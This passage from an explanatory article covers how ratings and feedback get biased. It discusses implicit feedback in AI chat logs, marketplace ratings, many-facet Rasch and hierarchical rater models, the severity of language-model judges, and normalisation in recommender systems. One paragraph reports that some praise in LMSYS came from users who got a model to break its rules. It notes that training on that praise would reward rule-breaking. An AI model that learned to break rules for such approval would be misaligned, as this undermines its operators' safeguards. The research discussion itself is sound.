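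Hong and colleagues looked at behaviour as well as wording. In sessions with a total of 65 dislikes, they found 10,337 cases in which users repeated a request, 4,773 in which they rephrased one, and 756 in which they skimmed, meaning they sent another message too soon to have read the answer properly. A language model checked the matches, but someone who repeats a request may just want a second version. The researchers based the limits for skimming on what users did before pressing dislike, so the limits may be less accurate for people who don't use the button.

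They also tested whether language models could predict a user's reaction from the conversation. All 26 models predicted good reactions too often. The most accurate, Claude Opus 4.7, correctly identified 89% of the answers that users had reacted well to but only 62% of those they had reacted badly to. A model they trained on user feedback identified 82% of the well-received answers and 72% of the badly received ones. A developer who filled in missing ratings using a model without this training would count too much silence as approval.

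The amount of feedback in a conversation depends on what counts as feedback. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labelled every message after the first in about a hundred conversations from two public collections, WildChat and LMSYS. More than half of these later messages contained feedback, nearly all of it negative. They counted a request such as "Could you label y-axis in this plot?" as negative feedback, because the first answer had not fully met the user's needs. Sentiment analysis would probably classify that request as neutral. Their automatic classifier, which used GPT-4o-mini, found only 36% of the feedback that people found in the same conversations.

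Praise was rare, and it did not always mean the answer was good. On average, the requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than other requests. In LMSYS, many of them came from users who were trying to get a model to break its rules and praised it when it did. Training a model to produce more of the praised answers would therefore reward some rule-breaking.

Liu and colleagues then used the negative feedback for training. GPT-4o-mini rewrote answers that users had criticised, either with the criticism in view or from the original request alone, and the researchers trained two small models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, on the rewritten answers. Using the criticisms from WildChat raised Vicuna-7B's score on MT-Bench, a set of short questions, from 6.4 to 6.9 out of 10, but lowered its score on WildBench, which has longer and more complex requests, from 28.0 to 23.4. Mistral-7B's WildBench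 score fell further, from 51.7 to 31.8. One possible explanation is that most WildBench requests already state exactly what the user wants. A model that has learned to add what earlier users requested only in follow-up messages may follow such requests less closely.

The last answer in a conversation gets no reply, and the user may have got what they needed or given up. In a sample of 2,000 complaints, Hong and colleagues found that over 83% of conversations ended immediately after the assistant handled the complaint poorly. Over several weeks, Nam and colleagues found that developers whose messages had been more negative were less likely to use the assistant again, though the correlation was weak (0.15). Counting every quiet ending as a success would therefore hide some of the worst failures.

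### Silent buyers

Online marketplaces dealt with this problem long before AI assistants did. On eBay, silent buyers are more like Ida than Paul. *Learning from Online Ratings* (Hui, Klein and Stahl, 2024) cites 2015 work by the economists Chris Nosko and Steven Tadelis, who found that buyers are less willing to leave a rating after a bad experience than after a good one. Nosko and Tadelis proposed dividing a seller's positive ratings by all of the seller's sales, including unrated ones. Suppose two sellers have each made 200 sales and received only positive ratings, one from 160 buyers and the other from 100. Both score 100% by the usual measure, but they score 80% and 50% by the new one.

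Loftin and colleagues' model explains why this can help. Suppose 95% of sales go well, and buyers rate 70% of the good sales positively and 20% of the bad ones negatively. The ratings are then 98.5% positive. Of the sales without a rating, 12% went badly, compared with 5% of all sales, so silence is evidence that something went wrong, although most silent buyers are still satisfied. If an AI assistant's users mainly give feedback to complain, treating silence as a bad sign would count satisfied users against the assistant.

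In *The Sound of Silence in Online Feedback*, Dellarocas and Wood tried to estimate how often traders report each kind of outcome in marketplaces where buyer and seller can both leave feedback. The Robert H. Smith School of Business (2008) suggested applying their approach to doctors. Patients who fear a lawsuit may keep quiet about a bad experience, which would make the published reviews too favourable and a missing review more likely than usual to mean a bad experience.

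Nosko and Tadelis's measure assumes that buyers are about equally likely to rate different sellers after the same experience, but Hui and colleagues give a reason to doubt this. In their model, buyers leave a rating when they learn something about the seller from a purchase, so a silent buyer may have got exactly what they expected. A seller with a long good record would then receive fewer ratings per sale than an equally good newcomer, and would look worse on Nosko and Tadelis's measure, which divides by all sales. Hui and colleagues estimate that a seller's record can still be informative after about 25 sales, despite the bias in who rates.

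## How do psychometric models separate a strict rater from weak work?

A low grade from Sam may mean that the story is weak or that Sam is strict. One grade can't show which, but many grades can if several people have rated some of the same stories. Psychologists separate the two explanations with *item response theory*, a family of models first developed for tests. In the simplest, the Rasch model, a pupil's chance of answering a question correctly depends only on the pupil's ability minus the question's difficulty. Ability and difficulty are on the same scale, and when they are equal, the pupil has an even chance of answering correctly.

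When people grade the answers, the score also depends on the grader. In 1989 John Linacre extended the Rasch model to include raters, and psychologists now widely use his *many-facet Rasch model*.

### The model term by term

The model describes how a rater chooses between neighbouring grades, such as "fair" and "good". The odds of the higher grade are its probability divided by the probability of the lower one. For grade k and the grade just below it, the natural logarithm of these odds is

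log(P_k / P_(k−1)) = q − d − s − t_k

Here q is the latent quality of the item, in units called logits. The difficulty d depends on the criterion. If raters score summaries for both accuracy and coverage, and high marks for coverage are harder to get, coverage has the larger d. The severity s depends on the rater, and each extra logit of severity divides the odds of the higher grade by about 2.7. The last term, t_k, depends on the grade, since the step from "good" to "excellent" may be harder than the step from "fair" to "good". A rater is equally likely to give either of two neighbouring grades when q equals d + s + t_k, so this sum is the rater's threshold in the sense used so far.

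With one criterion and only two grades, "no" and "yes", we can set d and t to zero, which leaves

P(yes) = 1 / (1 + e^−(q − s))

Suppose a story has a quality of 1. A lenient rater with a severity of −1 says "yes" with a probability of 0.88, and a strict rater with a severity of +1 does so with a probability of 0.50. This model is the same as the earlier one of Ruth and Sam, except that the errors follow a logistic distribution instead of a normal one and have the same spread for every rater.

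In the basic model all raters share the same t_k, so they can differ only in severity. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish use a version that gives each rater their own t_k values, so it also captures centrality. The next table compares two raters who grade items as poor, fair or good. Both have a severity of zero, but one has step values of −1 and 1, and the other has −2.5 and 2.5.

| | Poor | Fair | Good |
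|---|---|---|---|
| Steps at −1 and 1, item of quality 0 | 21% | 58% | 21% |
| Steps at −1 and 1, item of quality 2 | 1% | 27% | 72% |
| Steps at −2.5 and 2.5, item of quality 0 | 7% | 86% | 7% |
| Steps at −2.5 and 2.5, item of quality 2 | 1% | 62% | 37% |

The rater with widely spaced steps calls most items fair, including most of the better ones. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish therefore measure centrality by the standard deviation of a rater's steps. (One sentence in their paper links avoiding the extremes to closely spaced steps, but the table shows that the opposite is true.)

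### Why a strict rater's "yes" counts no more

Under the Rasch model, if the same panel judges every story, a "yes" from a strict rater raises our estimate of a story no more than a "yes" from a lenient one.

Suppose the raters make their mistakes independently. The probability of a whole set of answers is then the product of the probabilities of the single answers, which simplifies to

P(answers) = e^(n·q) · e^(−S) / D(q)

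where n is the number of raters who said "yes", S is the sum of those raters' severities, and D(q) is the product of 1 + e^(q − s) over the whole panel. To estimate quality, we ask which values of q make the observed answers most probable. S depends on who said "yes", but it multiplies the probability by the same factor whatever q is, so it makes no difference to the comparison. D(q) is the same for every story. Only n is left, so two stories with the same number of "yes" answers get the same estimate, whoever gave them. Statisticians call n a *sufficient statistic* for q.

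This is consistent with the earlier finding that a rarer signal usually has a higher likelihood ratio, although the two seem to conflict. An example with good stories of quality 1 and bad ones of quality −1 shows how both can be true.

| | "Yes" for a good story | "Yes" for a bad story | Likelihood ratio of "yes" | Likelihood ratio of "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient rater | 88% | 50% | 1.76 | 0.24 |
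| Strict rater | 50% | 12% | 4.19 | 0.57 |

The strict rater's "yes" is stronger evidence for the story than the lenient rater's. But if only the strict rater said "yes", the lenient rater's "no" is equally strong evidence against it, and the two likelihood ratios multiply to 1. They also multiply to 1 if only the lenient rater said "yes", so in both cases the editor has learned nothing about the story's quality. For a story of any given quality, a "yes" from the strict rater alone is 7.4 times less common than one from the lenient rater alone, so it has a higher surprisal, but it carries no more information about quality.

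Raters A and B come close to this pattern, so B's praise loses most of its advantage over A's once the editor knows that the other rater gave none. Some difference remains because A and B don't fit the Rasch model exactly. In that model, the odds of praise rise by the same factor from bad items to good ones for every rater, but the factor is 13.5 for A and about 25 for B.

Severity matters when different panels judge different stories. Suppose each story has two readers and gets one "yes". The story's most probable quality is −1 if both readers have a severity of −1, +1 if both have a severity of +1, and 0 if there is one of each. An editor who sends every story to every reader can just count the yeses, but an editor who divides the pile among her readers has to know how strict they are. The editor also has to know who said "no". If readers send a note only when they like a story, and she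 can't tell who else has read it, a strict reader's praise deserves more weight than a lenient one's.

Unequal weights within a panel come from discrimination, which generalised versions of the model measure with a slope a that multiplies q − s. In the formula above, n then becomes the sum of the slopes of the raters who said "yes". A rater with a slope of 2 counts as much as two raters with a slope of 1, regardless of how strict each of them is.

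### Which rater to ask

Severity also determines how much the editor can expect to learn from a rater about a particular story. Item response theory measures this with *Fisher information* rather than bits. For a yes/no answer under the Rasch model, Fisher information is P(yes) · P(no). The standard error of the quality estimate is roughly 1 divided by the square root of the panel's total Fisher information.

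The product is largest, at 0.25, when "yes" and "no" are equally likely, which happens when the rater's threshold equals the story's quality. An answer that is predictable from the story's quality adds little, whether it is "yes" or "no". For a story of quality 1, an answer from the strict rater supplies 0.25 and one from the lenient rater 0.105. Ten strict raters would therefore estimate the story's quality with a standard error of about 0.63, and matching that would take 24 lenient raters. For a story of quality −1, the values are reversed, and lenient raters give the more precise estimate.

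This is why Sam's notes were better for picking the best five stories and Ruth's for discarding the worse half. If the readers have different slopes, a steeper slope gives more information about stories near the reader's threshold, in proportion to the square of the slope, but that information falls off faster as a story's quality moves away from the threshold.

### Linking

The model can separate severity from quality only if the ratings connect the raters. Suppose Ruth reads one pile and Sam another, with no story in common. If we add 1 to Sam's severity and 1 to the quality of each of his stories, q − s stays the same, and so does the probability of every answer. More data of this kind can't show whether Sam is strict or his pile is weak. If a program reports a result anyway, that result depends on an added assumption, such as that both piles are equally good.

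*Linking* means having raters rate some of the same work. Suppose Ruth and Sam both read the same 100 stories. Ruth alone says "yes" to 30 of them, Sam alone to 5, and they agree on the rest. Under the Rasch model, a "yes" from Ruth alone is e^(Sam's severity − Ruth's severity) times as probable as a "yes" from Sam alone, whatever the story's quality. The ratio here is 30/5, or 6, so Sam is stricter by about log 6, or 1.8 logits.

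Only the disagreements contribute to this estimate, so it is less precise when the raters share few stories. With 30 and 5 disagreements, the standard error is √(1/30 + 1/5), or 0.48 logits. With 20 shared stories and the same proportions, there would be 6 and 1, and the standard error would be 1.08, too large to establish that Sam is stricter. The model can also compare Ruth with Sam indirectly if Ruth shares stories with Nora and Nora shares other stories with Sam, but the errors from both links add up.

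Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish suggest three to five raters per item and warn that groups of raters must overlap in the items they score. If one team of three reads half the stories and another team reads the other half, every story has three ratings, but the ratings can't show whether one team was stricter or had weaker stories.

All these severities are relative. If every reader became one logit more lenient, the answers would look the same as if every story had improved by one logit, so linking can't reveal an error that the whole panel shares.

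### When ratings repeat the same evidence

So far, raters have graded the same thing we wanted to measure. In an exam, however, raters grade answers, but the examiners want to know the pupil's ability. Similarly, AI developers collect ratings of single outputs to compare the models that produced them. If a hundred people rate one essay, we know a lot about the essay but still have only one piece of evidence about the pupil.

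The usual many-facet model overlooks this when analysts use it to estimate ability, because it treats every rating as separate evidence. Patz, Junker and colleagues (2002), in *The Hierarchical Rater Model for Rated Test Items*, explain that its estimates then appear to become perfectly precise as raters are added, although the pupil has answered no more questions. For ratings with normal errors, the variance of the error in a pupil's average score is

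v₁ / J + v₂ / (J · R)

where J is the number of questions, R is the number of ratings per answer, v₁ is the variance of a pupil's answers around the pupil's ability, and v₂ is the variance of ratings around the quality of an answer. More raters shrink only the second part. Suppose there are three questions and both variances are 1.

| Ratings per answer | Correct standard error | Standard error if all ratings count as independent |
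|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.58 |
| 6 | 0.62 | 0.33 |
| 100 | 0.58 | 0.08 |

The *hierarchical rater model* avoids the mistake by separating two stages. First, the pupil produces an answer that deserves a certain score, called the ideal rating. The probability of each ideal rating depends on the pupil's ability and the question's difficulty. Second, each rater reports a score that may differ from the ideal rating. The probabilities of the reported scores follow a bell curve centred on the ideal rating plus the rater's bias, and the curve is wider for less consistent raters. Each rater thus has a table of probabilities like those in Dawid and Skene's model. Extra ratings improve the estimate of the ideal rating, but they can't provide more information about the pupil than the ideal rating itself would.

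Patz and colleagues applied the model to a Florida mathematics test. 557 pupils each answered 11 questions, and 38 raters gave six ratings to each answer. In an analysis of three of the questions, one rater had a bias of −0.25 points and a spread of 0.72. By their formula, when an answer deserves 2 out of 4, this rater has about a 52% chance of giving a 2, a 32% chance of giving a 1 and a 12% chance of giving a 3. Another rater gave the ideal score almost every time, though the ideal score is in effect the raters' consensus.

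They also report 95% intervals for the abilities of five pupils. With three questions and two ratings per answer, the intervals were 2.5 logits wide on average. With all 11 questions, the average fell to 1.7, but increasing the ratings per answer from two to six did not reduce it further. Some pupils' intervals widened, perhaps because the additional raters disagreed about the answers.

The researchers also tested the two models on simulated pupils. For a pupil of middling ability, the many-facet model's interval was 1.3 logits wide and the hierarchical model's was 2.2. For the weakest and strongest pupils, only the hierarchical model's interval contained the true ability. However, the researchers had generated the simulated data with the hierarchical model, which favoured it. The hierarchical model also fitted the real Florida data far better, even after a penalty for its extra parameters.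 But those parameters included each rater's consistency, which the many-facet model lacked, so avoiding the double counting isn't the only reason for the better fit.

### A new ranking of AI summaries

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish applied the many-facet model to the OpenAI summary ratings in which they had found low kappas. In this dataset, 15 raters gave 6,312 ratings to summaries of 639 news articles. The summaries came from 19 sources: 17 language model versions, human writers, and a rule that copies an article's first three sentences. Raters scored each summary for coverage, accuracy, coherence and overall quality.

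By average score, a large model called T5 ranked first among the language models, followed by a model trained on summaries of news articles and then one trained on human feedback. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish then fitted a statistical model that treats the grades as ordered steps but ignores differences between raters, which moved the human-feedback model up to second. When they added the raters' severity and centrality (the tendency to keep to the middle of the scale), the human-feedback model ranked first. A smaller model trained on human feedback came second, and both ranked above T5 and the summaries written by people. The researchers explain that the raters who scored the top model were severe and high in centrality. One of them, Rater 10, stood out for centrality across many of the sources.

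If the new ranking is right, a developer who relied on the averages would have chosen the wrong model. But the ranking is uncertain. Only 371 summaries had scores from two or more raters, so the links between raters were sparse. The researchers tried to fit one statistical model to all the sources, but the data could not identify it, so they fitted a separate one for each source, each with its own zero point. If each of these models sets the raters' average severity to zero, a source that all the raters had marked too harshly would just look weak.

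The same rater's estimated severity also varied from one source to another. A rater who is especially hard on one AI model may be biased against it or may have noticed real faults in it, and it is impossible to tell which from these ratings. Most raters scored all 19 summaries of each article they worked on, so constant differences in severity between raters would have affected all sources about equally. The change in ranking may therefore depend on the severities that varied by source, which are the hardest to interpret. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish call their results a proof of concept, and the ranking needs confirmation from data with more overlap.

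### How severe are AI judges?

Language models now do much of the rating, and several 2026 studies have measured their severity against people's. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, used social media comments that 11,143 people had rated for hatefulness with ten questions. They had nine language models answer the same questions about 70 of the comments, each of which had over 200 human ratings. They fixed the hatefulness of the comments and the difficulty of the questions at the values estimated from people, then estimated the AI models' severities and the steps between answers on the human scale.

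In this case, "high quality" means very hateful, so a severe rater seldom calls a comment hateful. All nine models were less severe than the median person, with severities from −0.18 logits for GPT-5.4 to −1.27 for Llama 3.3 70B. Their odds of choosing the more hateful of two neighbouring answers were 1.2 to 3.6 times those of a rater with severity 0. Across 33 models, severity correlated at 0.52 with a general index of capability, so more capable models tended to be closer to people.

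A single severity value doesn't fully describe these models. They were more likely than expected to apply the general label "hate speech" but less likely to say that a comment dehumanised people or called for genocide. In one case, 75% of people said that a comment called for genocide, compared with only 11% of the models' answers. When the researchers reversed the order of the questions, four of the models became significantly less likely to choose the more hateful answers. Subtracting a single severity value from each model's ratings would not remove any of these differences.

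Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 language models grade 977 Brazilian practice essays, three times each, on the national exam's scale from 0 to 1,000. The most lenient, Llama 3.3 70B, averaged 30 points above the human scores, and the most severe, Claude Sonnet 4.6, averaged 189 points below. Yet their scores correlated almost equally well with the human scores, at 0.50 and 0.53. All 12 correlations were between 0.47 and 0.56, so someone who chose a judge by its correlation with human scores could easily pick one that was 200 points stricter than another.

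The human scores came from essay-correction websites that give no details about their raters, which makes the zero point uncertain but doesn't affect the 219-point gap between the models. In a second test, on English essays that two trained raters had each scored, the raters' averages differed by at most 1% of the scale, while the models' averages spanned 15% to 33% of it. Comparing two people with 11 models exaggerates the contrast, but on a measure that accounts for this, severity still varied 8 to 15 times as much among the models as among the trained raters.

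Severity also changed with each new version of a model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the Brazilian essays 133 points lower than version 4.5 did, while one of Amazon's Nova models became 125 points more lenient. A school that switched versions during the year could mistake this shift for a change in its pupils' writing.

Llama 3.3 70B was the most lenient of the 12 models on the Brazilian essays, but the most inclined of the nine to judge comments hateful. On the English essays, it was stricter than the human raters, as was every other model in that test. Asking for one overall score instead of five separate ones also changed some models' severity considerably on the same Brazilian essays. A model's severity therefore seems to depend on the task and the prompt, so a correction estimated on one task may not work on another.

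Sunkavalli estimated each model's average severity from 100 essays with human scores and subtracted it, which reduced the typical (root-mean-square) error from 191 points to 160. Much of the remaining error is disagreement about particular essays, which subtracting a constant can't remove. Severity may also vary with essay quality. The models appeared to overrate weak Brazilian essays and underrate strong ones, but errors in the human scores would produce some of this pattern on their own. In a check that avoids this problem, using four sets of English essays, two sets showed the same pattern, one showed none, and one showed the reverse.

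Sunkavalli had also expected that correcting for severity would change which models agreed best with people. The correction reordered 16 pairs of models, but chance could explain each change. The test could detect only large changes, so it may have missed smaller ones.

Other biases can matter more than severity when AI judges compare two answers instead of scoring one. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (Katoch, Selby and colleagues, 2026) proposes a model that combines scores and comparisons, with terms for severity, the position of an answer, its length, and whether the judge comes from the same company as the model it is judging. On a public benchmark, the corrected and uncorrected rankings had a Kendall correlation of 0.80, meaning about one pair of models in ten switched order. The paper reports bias estimates for position, length and shared company, but not for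 severity. It finds that the judge, GPT-4, favoured models from its own company, yet the correction moved those models up, which is hard to explain.

Even after a correction for severity, people and AI judges may disagree about quality. In *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026) fitted one many-facet model to eight people's ratings of 1,600 summaries and another to the ratings of 17 small language models. The two sets of quality estimates correlated at only 0.37. The rank correlation rose to 0.69 with only the three expert raters and the seven largest AI judges, so much of the disagreement came from less skilled raters. Even in this smaller group, people and AI judges had trouble with different summaries, as the errors left after the models accounted for quality and severity had a rank correlation of only 0.09.

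### Should the ratings fit the model?

Followers of Rasch insist on *invariance*, meaning that a comparison between two raters should not depend on which items they rated, and a comparison between two items should not depend on who rated them. The estimate of Sam's severity based on his disagreements with Ruth has this property, because it is the same on average whether the stories they both rated are good or bad.

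When raters have different slopes, invariance fails because which rater looks stricter can depend on the quality of the items. Suppose two raters both have a threshold of 0, but one has a slope of 2 and the other a slope of 0.5. They say "yes" to an item of quality 1 with probabilities of 0.88 and 0.62, and to an item of quality −1 with probabilities of 0.12 and 0.38. The first rater is more lenient with good items and stricter with bad ones, so neither is stricter across all items.

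The Rasch school takes such a result to mean that something is wrong with the ratings. Its followers would look for the cause and rewrite the criteria or retrain the raters, rather than add slopes to the model. Sachdeva and Boudol give an example of how this can help. When they fitted the model to the AI ratings alone, the steps between the five possible answers about violence were out of order, which suggests that the language models didn't use the answers as five increasing grades. An agreement statistic would not have revealed the problem, because the models agreed closely on that question (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.76). The remedy is to merge some of the answers, as the designers of the questions had already done for human raters.

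Mignemi, Martinková and Paganin (2026), in *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model*, argue for fitting the model to the raters instead. They think it unrealistic to assume that all raters are equally consistent and all criteria equally informative, so their model gives each rater and each criterion its own slope, or discrimination. A rater's severity can vary from one subject to the next and can depend on the quality of the previous subject, as when an average essay looks worse after a brilliant one. A rater's discrimination can also change as the rater learns or gets tired. The model includes a term for how well each subject does on each criterion, regardless of rater, which addresses the double counting that the hierarchical model corrects.

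This flexibility requires more data. The model can estimate how severe a rater is towards one subject only if the rater scores that subject on several criteria, because bias and random error look the same in a single score. A rater's slope also depends on how well they agree with the other raters. If most raters of a medical answer are laypeople and one is a doctor who notices a dangerous mistake, the model may give the doctor a low slope and therefore little weight. The Rasch model would weight all raters equally, so the doctor would count for more but would still be outvoted.

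Weighting raters equally suits an exam board that trains its raters closely and has to explain to pupils how it arrived at their marks. Equal weights are harder to defend for crowdsourced feedback, where a model with a slope for each rater can reduce the influence of careless raters, provided each has rated enough items for the slope to be estimated well.

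## How do recommender systems put users on one scale?

A recommender system suggests films, books or other products by predicting how much a particular user will like them. Tastes differ, so disagreement between users is part of what the system needs to learn, whereas an exam board wants one fair mark for each pupil and treats disagreement between raters mostly as a nuisance. The recommender system still has to separate users' tastes from their rating habits.

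Suppose Ana and Ben have each rated 16 films out of five stars. Ana gave eight 4s and eight 5s, so her ratings have a mean of 4.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5. Ben gave three 1s, five 2s, five 3s and three 4s, for a mean of 2.5 and a standard deviation of 1. Ana gave one thriller a 5, and Ben gave it a 4. The table shows these two ratings after each of the main corrections. The units differ from row to row, so only comparisons within a row make sense.

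| Method | Ana's 5 | Ben's 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Raw rating | 5 | 4 |
| Minus the user's mean | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| z-score | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Percentile, ties take the highest position | 94 | 94 |
| Percentile, ties take the lowest position | 53 | 82 |
| Decoupling normalisation | 0.75 | 0.91 |
| Minus the overall mean and the user's offset | 0.85 | 1.08 |
| Expected quality, with the user's own thresholds | 0.64 | 1.15 |

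### Means and z-scores

The simplest correction subtracts the user's mean from each rating. GroupLens, a 1994 system that recommended articles on the discussion network Usenet, used it to combine the ratings of a user's "neighbours", meaning other users with similar tastes. The predicted rating of an item for user a is

r̄_a + Σ w_u · (r_u − r̄_u) / Σ w_u

where r_u is neighbour u's rating of the item, r̄_u is that neighbour's mean, r̄_a is the mean of user a, and w_u measures how similar the two users' tastes are. Suppose Carla has a mean of 3.5 and hasn't seen the thriller. If Ana is her only neighbour, the raw ratings predict a 5 for Carla and the corrected ones a 4. If Ben is her only neighbour, the raw prediction is 4 and the corrected one is 5.

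Mean-centring, as this is called, discards the level of each user's ratings but keeps their spread. Ben's 4 therefore counts three times as much as Ana's 5, partly because Ana never moves more than half a star from her mean. The z-score also divides by the user's standard deviation:

z = (r_u − r̄_u) / σ_u

The system multiplies the result by Carla's standard deviation before adding it to her mean. If her standard deviation is 0.8, the prediction for Carla is now 4.3 from Ana's rating and 4.7 from Ben's. Dividing by each user's standard deviation discards any difference in how strongly people feel, since a user who loves some films and hates others ends up with the same spread as one who is only mildly pleased or bored.

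In *Trust your neighbors*, a survey of neighbour-based methods, Nikolakopoulos, Ning and colleagues (2021) mention two practical drawbacks of z-scores. A z-score is undefined for anyone who has given every item the same rating, because the standard deviation is then zero, and z-scores more often lead to predictions outside the rating scale. Both corrections can also make a careful chooser look like a lenient rater, since somebody who picks only films they are sure to enjoy will have a high mean.

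Herlocker, Konstan and Riedl (2002), in *An Empirical Analysis of Design Choices in Neighborhood-Based Collaborative Filtering Algorithms*, compared these methods on 100,000 ratings by 943 users of MovieLens, a film recommendation site. They withheld ten ratings from each user, predicted them from the rest, and measured the mean absolute error, the average distance in stars between prediction and rating. Across 404 versions of the neighbour method, mean-centring was significantly more accurate than raw ratings. The z-score was slightly more accurate than mean-centring, but not significantly.

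They also tested predicting a film's rating by averaging everybody's ratings of it, without accounting for taste. The error was 0.835 stars with raw ratings, 0.790 with z-scores and 0.784 with mean-centring. Part of this gain comes from starting with the recipient's own mean, whereas the raw method predicts the same number for everyone. The corrected methods would therefore do better even if the other users all had identical rating habits.

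An earlier study by the same group, from 1999, found that mean-centring worked slightly better than z-scores, according to *Flatter is better* (Mansoury, Burke and Mobasher, 2019). Nikolakopoulos and colleagues cite later work in which z-scores helped more. The evidence for correcting the mean is therefore much firmer than the evidence for also correcting the spread. Herlocker and colleagues observed that the largest difference between users' ratings was a shift up or down, which would explain why removing it gives most of the improvement.

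### Ranks within a user's own ratings

Subtracting and dividing treats stars as equal steps, so that going from 4 to 5 means as much as going from 1 to 2. A percentile uses only the order of a user's ratings. Mansoury and colleagues sort a user's n ratings from lowest to highest and convert each one to

percentile = 100 × position / (n + 1)

Most users give the same rating many times, so the rule for ties decides whether a rarely used top rating gets a higher percentile than a frequently used one. Ana's eight 5s occupy positions 9 to 16. If tied ratings all get the highest position in their group, her 5 has a percentile of 94, the same as Ben's 4. If they all get the lowest, her 5 drops to 53 and Ben's 4 only to 82, because he has just three 4s.

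Decoupling normalisation, which Rong Jin and Luo Si described in 2004, settles the matter by going halfway. It replaces a rating r with

(share of the user's ratings at or below r) − ½ × (share of the user's ratings equal to r)

This gives 0.75 for Ana's 5 (1 − ½ × 0.5) and 0.91 for Ben's 4 (1 − ½ × 0.19). Mansoury and colleagues report that Jin and Si found this method more effective than Gaussian normalisation, which is closely related to the z-score.

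All these rank methods discard both how far apart a user's ratings are and how satisfied the user is in general. Discarding too much information can hurt performance. In *Preference-Based Graphic Models for Collaborative Filtering*, Jin et al. built one model that separates a user's preferences from their ratings and another that uses only the order in which the user prefers items. On two sets of film ratings, the first model beat all five existing methods they tried, while the order-only model did much worse than the first.

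Mansoury and colleagues tested percentiles on four public datasets with several recommendation methods. They scored each user's top ten recommendations by nDCG, which is higher when the items the user liked best are nearer the top of the list. The next table gives their results for matrix factorisation (explained below), with tied ratings all assigned the middle position among them.

| Dataset | Raw ratings | z-scores | Percentiles |
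|---|---|---|---|
| BookCrossing (books) | 0.009 | 0.008 | 0.014 |
| CiaoDVD (films) | 0.019 | 0.005 | 0.024 |
| FilmTrust (films) | 0.078 | 0.092 | 0.314 |
| MovieLens, 1 million ratings | 0.116 | 0.116 | 0.156 |

A more elaborate form of matrix factorisation improved less, from 0.145 to 0.157 on MovieLens, and the neighbour method from GroupLens did equally well with all the inputs. So percentiles can help a lot, but how much depends on the recommendation method.

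Percentiles leave the order of each user's ratings unchanged, so the gain must come from how the system learns from the numbers. Mansoury and colleagues attribute it to a flatter distribution, in which users' ratings cover the scale more evenly. Flatter inputs went with better recommendations in their data, but they compared only five inputs per dataset, three of which were percentiles with different rules for ties. Percentiles plausibly help because they spread out the ratings of people like Ana. Her 4s and 5s are one star apart on a scale that spans four stars, but 47 points apart on a 100-point scale under either rule for ties above. A system that confuses her 4s with her 5s therefore makes a larger error, and training corrects larger errors more strongly.

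Percentiles work badly for users who always give the same rating. In the CiaoDVD dataset, more than half of all users did this, and almost 40% of all users gave only 5s. If tied ratings all take the highest position in the tie, a user with three 1s and a user with three 5s get the same percentiles. Mansoury and colleagues therefore add a few artificial ratings at every level before calculating the percentiles, and then remove them. With two added at each level, a user with three 3s gets a percentile of 64 for each, and a user with three 5s gets 93 for each.

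This smoothing assumes that the meaning of a star rating comes partly from the printed scale. If we apply it to the thriller, with ties at the highest position, Ana's 5 rises to 96 and Ben's 4 falls to 89, so Ana is ahead again. Smoothing slightly improved most of the results, including those on MovieLens, where no user had given the same rating to everything they rated.

### Offsets for users and items

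Means, z-scores and percentiles compare each rating with the user's other ratings, and so assume that everyone rates equally good films. Systems can relax this assumption by estimating the users' habits and the films' quality together. Koren and Bell, in *Advances in Collaborative Filtering*, describe how they did it with the data of the Netflix Prize, a competition that offered outsiders a prize for predicting film ratings 10% more accurately than Netflix's own system. A *baseline predictor* adds three numbers:

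baseline = μ + b_u + b_i

Here μ is the average of all ratings, b_u is the user's offset and b_i is the item's offset. In their example, the average rating is 3.7 stars, *Titanic* gets half a star more than the average film, and Joe, a critical user, gives 0.3 stars less than others. The baseline for Joe's rating of *Titanic* is then 3.9 stars.

A simple way to estimate the offsets starts with the films and then averages what is left of each user's ratings:

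b_u = Σ (r − μ − b_i) / (10 + n)

where n is the number of films the user has rated. The 10 is a typical value for the Netflix data and pulls the offsets of users with few ratings towards zero. If μ is 3.6 and Ana's films are average on the whole, her offset is 16 × 0.9 / 26, or 0.55. Ben's is −0.68. If the thriller is also an average film, Ana's 5 exceeds her baseline by 0.85 stars and Ben's 4 exceeds his by 1.08. But if other users' ratings show that the films Ana watches are 0.7 stars better than average, most of her high mean comes from the films. Her offset falls to 0.12, and her 5 then exceeds her baseline by 1.28 stars, more than Ben's 4 does.

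In the Netflix data, the offsets had a standard deviation of 0.41 stars for users and 0.48 for films, so users differed in leniency nearly as much as films did in how well people liked them. According to Ma et al. (2017), subtracting the baseline is the most popular way to normalise ratings.

Matrix factorisation adds taste to the baseline. It gives each user and each film a short list of numbers, learned from the ratings, and predicts

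rating = μ + b_u + b_i + p_u · q_i

The product p_u · q_i is large when the user's numbers match the film's. One number might distinguish comedies from dramas. The system learns all the terms by minimising its squared errors on known ratings, plus a penalty for large values.

A user's offset, b_u, is the same for every film, so it can't change the order in which the system recommends films to that user. It matters because it keeps the user's leniency or harshness from distorting the other terms. Without it, a film watched mostly by lenient users would get too high a b_i, and the system would recommend it too widely. When Knyazev and Oosterhuis (2023) added user and film offsets to their own model in *A Lightweight Method for Modeling Confidence in Recommendations with Learned Beta Distributions*, the root-mean-square error on ten million MovieLens ratings fell from 0.793 to 0.776 stars.

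Offsets correct the level of a user's ratings but not their spread. Matrix factorisation can partly account for the spread by giving users with a wide scale larger numbers in p_u, which stretches their predicted likes and dislikes. Larger numbers could then reflect either a wide scale or strong tastes, but this matters little if the only aim is to predict the user's ratings.

If correcting the mean removed all differences in rating habits, a system should gain little by training on users with similar habits. Sun, Kong and colleagues (2023), in *Less Can Be More*, tested such training with 6,724 active MovieLens users. They called the 2,861 users who gave three stars or fewer to over 30% of their films pessimistic, and the rest optimistic. When a neighbour method that already used mean-centring learned only from other pessimists, the share of good films in its top eight recommendations for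 pessimistic users rose from 27% to 32%. Optimistic users' recommendations hardly changed, and matrix factorisation showed no significant benefit from the split. Pessimists may also differ from optimists in taste or in the films they choose, so the result doesn't prove that mean-centring left differences in scale.

### Thresholds for each user

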